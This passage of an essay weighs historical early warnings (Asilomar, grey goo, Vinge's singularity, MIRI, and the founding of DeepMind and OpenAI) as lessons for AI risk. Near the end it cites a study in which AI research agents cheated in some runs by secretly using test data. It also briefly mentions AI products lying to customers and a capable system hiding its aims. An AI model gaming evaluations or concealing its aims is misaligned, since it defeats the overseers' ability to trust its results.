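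The rules soon loosened. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a December 1978 revision that suggested shifting the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. The NIH exempted more experiments from review into the early 1980s, as *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* explains. But the rules now also cover synthetic DNA, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

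Imperiale and Casadevall think the original fears were greatly overstated. Berg (2004), the organiser, reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that hundreds of millions of experiments have been done without a documented hazard to public health. That record does not make the halt a mistake, because, as Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, the scientists did not need to think a disaster likely to take precautions. The halt lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments, and the rules changed as evidence came in.

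Nobody knows whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. Grace imagines an organism that escapes about once a month, and precautions that halve the rate. The precautions would halve the harm if each escape caused a brief stomach ache, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month. The scientists might also have hesitated to close down a large field. Many thought nobody should constrain science and wanted to write their own rules before the government did.

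The meeting had benefits even if the danger was not real. Newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes carelessly, and the rules forced them to learn better habits. Berg thinks the scientists also won public trust by raising the alarm themselves.

Asilomar is weaker support for early attention in Chalmers's sense because it dealt with experiments people could already do. Grace found no sign that anyone there prepared for a risk more than fifteen years away. The organisers deliberately left out biological warfare. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme at the time. Berg defends the narrow agenda on the grounds that the meeting lasted only three days and wider problems still seemed far off.

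Money was not yet a large obstacle either. Shortly before the meeting, Berg learned that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if others had known, the effort at self-regulation would have looked self-serving. He concludes that people should debate a technology before large financial interests depend on it, but such interests already depend on AI.

### The alarm over grey goo

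In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired*. He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put self-replicating weapons within the reach of small groups. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and no longer seeking some kinds of knowledge. Governments chose to develop nanotechnology instead. The United States announced a national programme the same year, and other countries followed.

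Joy's essay helped make grey goo famous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) featured a deadly swarm of tiny machines. In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later wrote that he had never used the expression. The ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanomaterials. The British government then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the whole field of nanotechnology.

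Their July 2004 report found no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines were a realistic prospect for the foreseeable future. Its main safety concern was ordinary nanoparticles, which people might breathe in and which could be more toxic than larger pieces of the same substance. It recommended that regulators treat a chemical produced as nanoparticles as a new substance, and called for research on the health effects. In 2007 the government's science advisers found that the government had made too little progress on that research.

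The alarm over nanotechnology may have increased attention to its nearer risks overall, because it helped prompt the inquiry that put nanoparticles at the top of the list. Nobody can say whether the government would have ordered a study without the headlines. Critics who said the alarm drew attention away from nearer risks were partly right, since newspapers found it easier to write about killer robots than about particles in sunscreen.

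Drexler argued in 2004 that leaders of nanotechnology research, afraid that public concern would endanger their funding, had tried to exclude molecular manufacturing from the field instead of studying whether it could work. If he was right, the scare about molecular manufacturing made the technology harder to investigate. No replicator of the kind Drexler described exists 40 years later, but neither Joy nor anyone else can take much credit for that, because the main reason seems to be that nobody knows how to build one.

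### Vinge's window

Vinge's warning is easier to judge because he gave dates. People had been saying for decades that AI was thirty years away, so in 1993 he specified a range of 2005 to 2030 to avoid ambiguity.

In December 2026 the window has four years left, and superintelligence did not arrive before it opened. His claim that the means would exist by 2023 is harder to judge. The models of that year made elementary mistakes, but developers were already training very large neural networks on human writing and then by trial and error, the main methods behind today's systems. He was about right if those methods lead to superintelligence within a few years, and wrong if they stall.

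The singularity has not happened, since people still direct AI research and no system outperforms them in nearly every field. Some current forecasts are earlier than the latest date Vinge expected, and others are later. Ord's median is eight years after that date.

The years without a singularity count against Vinge's forecast less than it may seem. Suppose he had put 90% on the 26 years from 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and 5% on later dates. The last four years would then have had about 14%. With the earlier years ruled out, the chance of a singularity by 2030 would still be 14/(14 + 5), or about 73%. These odds are invented, and the calculation doesn't show whether he had good reasons for his forecast. For example, he expected amplifying human minds to be an easier route than AI, but AI has advanced much faster.

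Even if Vinge's date turns out right, that alone will not make his warning useful. His essay led to no treaty or halt. Its clearest effect was on readers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who read Vinge as a teenager in the 1990s and decided to work on bringing the singularity about.

### An institute that reversed course

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to build a superintelligence soon. The institute guessed on an early version of its website that its system would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

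The institute was founded to bring about the event it later warned about. As Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not be kind by default, the institute shifted from building AI to studying how to make it safe. From 2006 it held annual conferences called the Singularity Summit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2013 it dropped the word "singularity", renamed itself MIRI, and concentrated on the mathematics of how a highly capable system might reason and keep its goals.

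That research produced ideas that others still use, but no method for aligning a real system. In 2020 MIRI said that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024, 24 years after it set out to build superintelligence itself, it announced that it would prioritize public communication and policy. It now seeks an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

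### Whether the warnings backfired

By then, other people had taken up the original plan. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit and used the occasion to meet Thiel, whose fund became one of their first large investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had come to fear AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

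Fear of Google then helped create OpenAI. Elon Musk, who had been publicly recommending Bostrom's book on superintelligence, worried about leaving the technology in Google's hands. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They launched OpenAI that December. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the risks of AI, gave it $30 million. A group of employees left OpenAI, partly out of concern about safety, and founded Anthropic, another competitor, in 2021. Each company could argue, much as Szilard had for an American bomb, that a more dangerous rival might otherwise build the technology first.

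In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew firsthand why OpenAI began, though he may also have enjoyed teasing a critic. The investments and emails are better evidence that the warnings influenced particular people.

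It is unclear how much sooner powerful AI arrived because of these warnings. Legg had studied machine superintelligence for his doctorate before DeepMind existed. Neural networks began to win image-recognition contests in 2012 for reasons unrelated to the singularity, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Large companies would have pursued such profitable technology anyway. But OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on scaling up its models, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its rivals to move faster. This history is consistent with an acceleration of one year or of several.

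The warnings also helped produce a research field with some measurable results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of the field's work. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to make small open models less prone to ten faults, such as deception, flattery and giving in to tricks that bypass safety rules. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score.

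For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers covered. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had one attempt, while the agents' best was the top of roughly 150 scored methods. The agents cheated in about 2.4% of their runs, for example by secretly using test data.

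The agents relied on human researchers, who had already turned these faults into benchmarks that a computer could score. The problems that worried Good and Vinge are harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on such problems could look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor AI notice. Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that the field can now fix faults it knows how to measure, but much weaker evidence that the field has made a takeover by AI less likely.

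Safety research has also sped up AI development. Christiano and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training from human feedback partly to make systems do what people want. Developers later used it to turn models that only continued a text into assistants that could hold a conversation, which made ChatGPT possible as a product.

Whether the warnings did more good than harm depends largely on what would have happened without them. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that the risk would have been 30% without the field, and that the warnings brought superintelligence forward by three years. If the field would not have existed without the warnings, they lowered the risk by ten percentage points. But suppose that the same field would have grown up anyway, once AI systems began to misbehave in public, and that each extra year of its work would have cut the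 remaining risk by a tenth. Without the warnings, three more years of work would then have reduced the risk to 14.6%, so the warnings raised it by more than five percentage points.

Neither case is quite right. Companies would surely have studied why their products lied to customers. They might have had less reason to study whether a much more capable system would hide its aims, because that fault had not yet harmed them.

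### What a handful of cases can show

These histories are enough to refute some sweeping claims. Szilard showed that someone can foresee a weapon a decade ahead, and the physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 showed that scientists can hold back their own work. OpenAI shows that someone who takes a warning seriously may respond by joining the race to build the technology.

These few historical cases cannot show how often warnings help. Even if historians agreed that three out of five early warnings had done good, and the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample is also not random, because people remember warnings about famous technologies and forget most of the false alarms, and a warning that failed to prevent human extinction would have left nobody to record it.

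AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) shows how few good comparisons there are. It looked for past efforts resembling early work on AI, in which people acted at least fifteen years ahead on a novel danger that most experts dismissed. It listed four, but all concern nuclear weapons, so they are closer to one case than to four: Szilard's patent, his later secrecy campaign, the letter to Roosevelt, and a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that imagined atomic bombs.

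The cases also differ in ways that make it hard to tell why some warnings got a full response.

| Warning | Time before the feared event | Who had to cooperate | Was the danger real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | 11 years | Every capable laboratory | Yes |
| Ignition of the atmosphere, 1942 | 3 years | One project | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Months | A small field and its funders | Apparently not |
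| Joy on nanotechnology, 2000 | Unknown | Governments and companies worldwide | Not so far |
| Vinge on the singularity, 1993 | At least 33 years | Governments and companies worldwide | Unsettled |

People responded most fully to the warnings about the atmosphere and recombinant DNA, where a small community could act on its own. In both cases the danger turned out to be slight or absent, so neither shows that such a response can prevent a real disaster. AI looks more like the nuclear case, in which one unwilling laboratory was enough to make the pact fail.

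Other cases would give a more encouraging picture. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of these gases, and the ozone layer is now recovering. The danger was real and required a worldwide response. But scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica two years before the agreement, manufacturers could develop substitutes, and there was time to act after the damage became visible.
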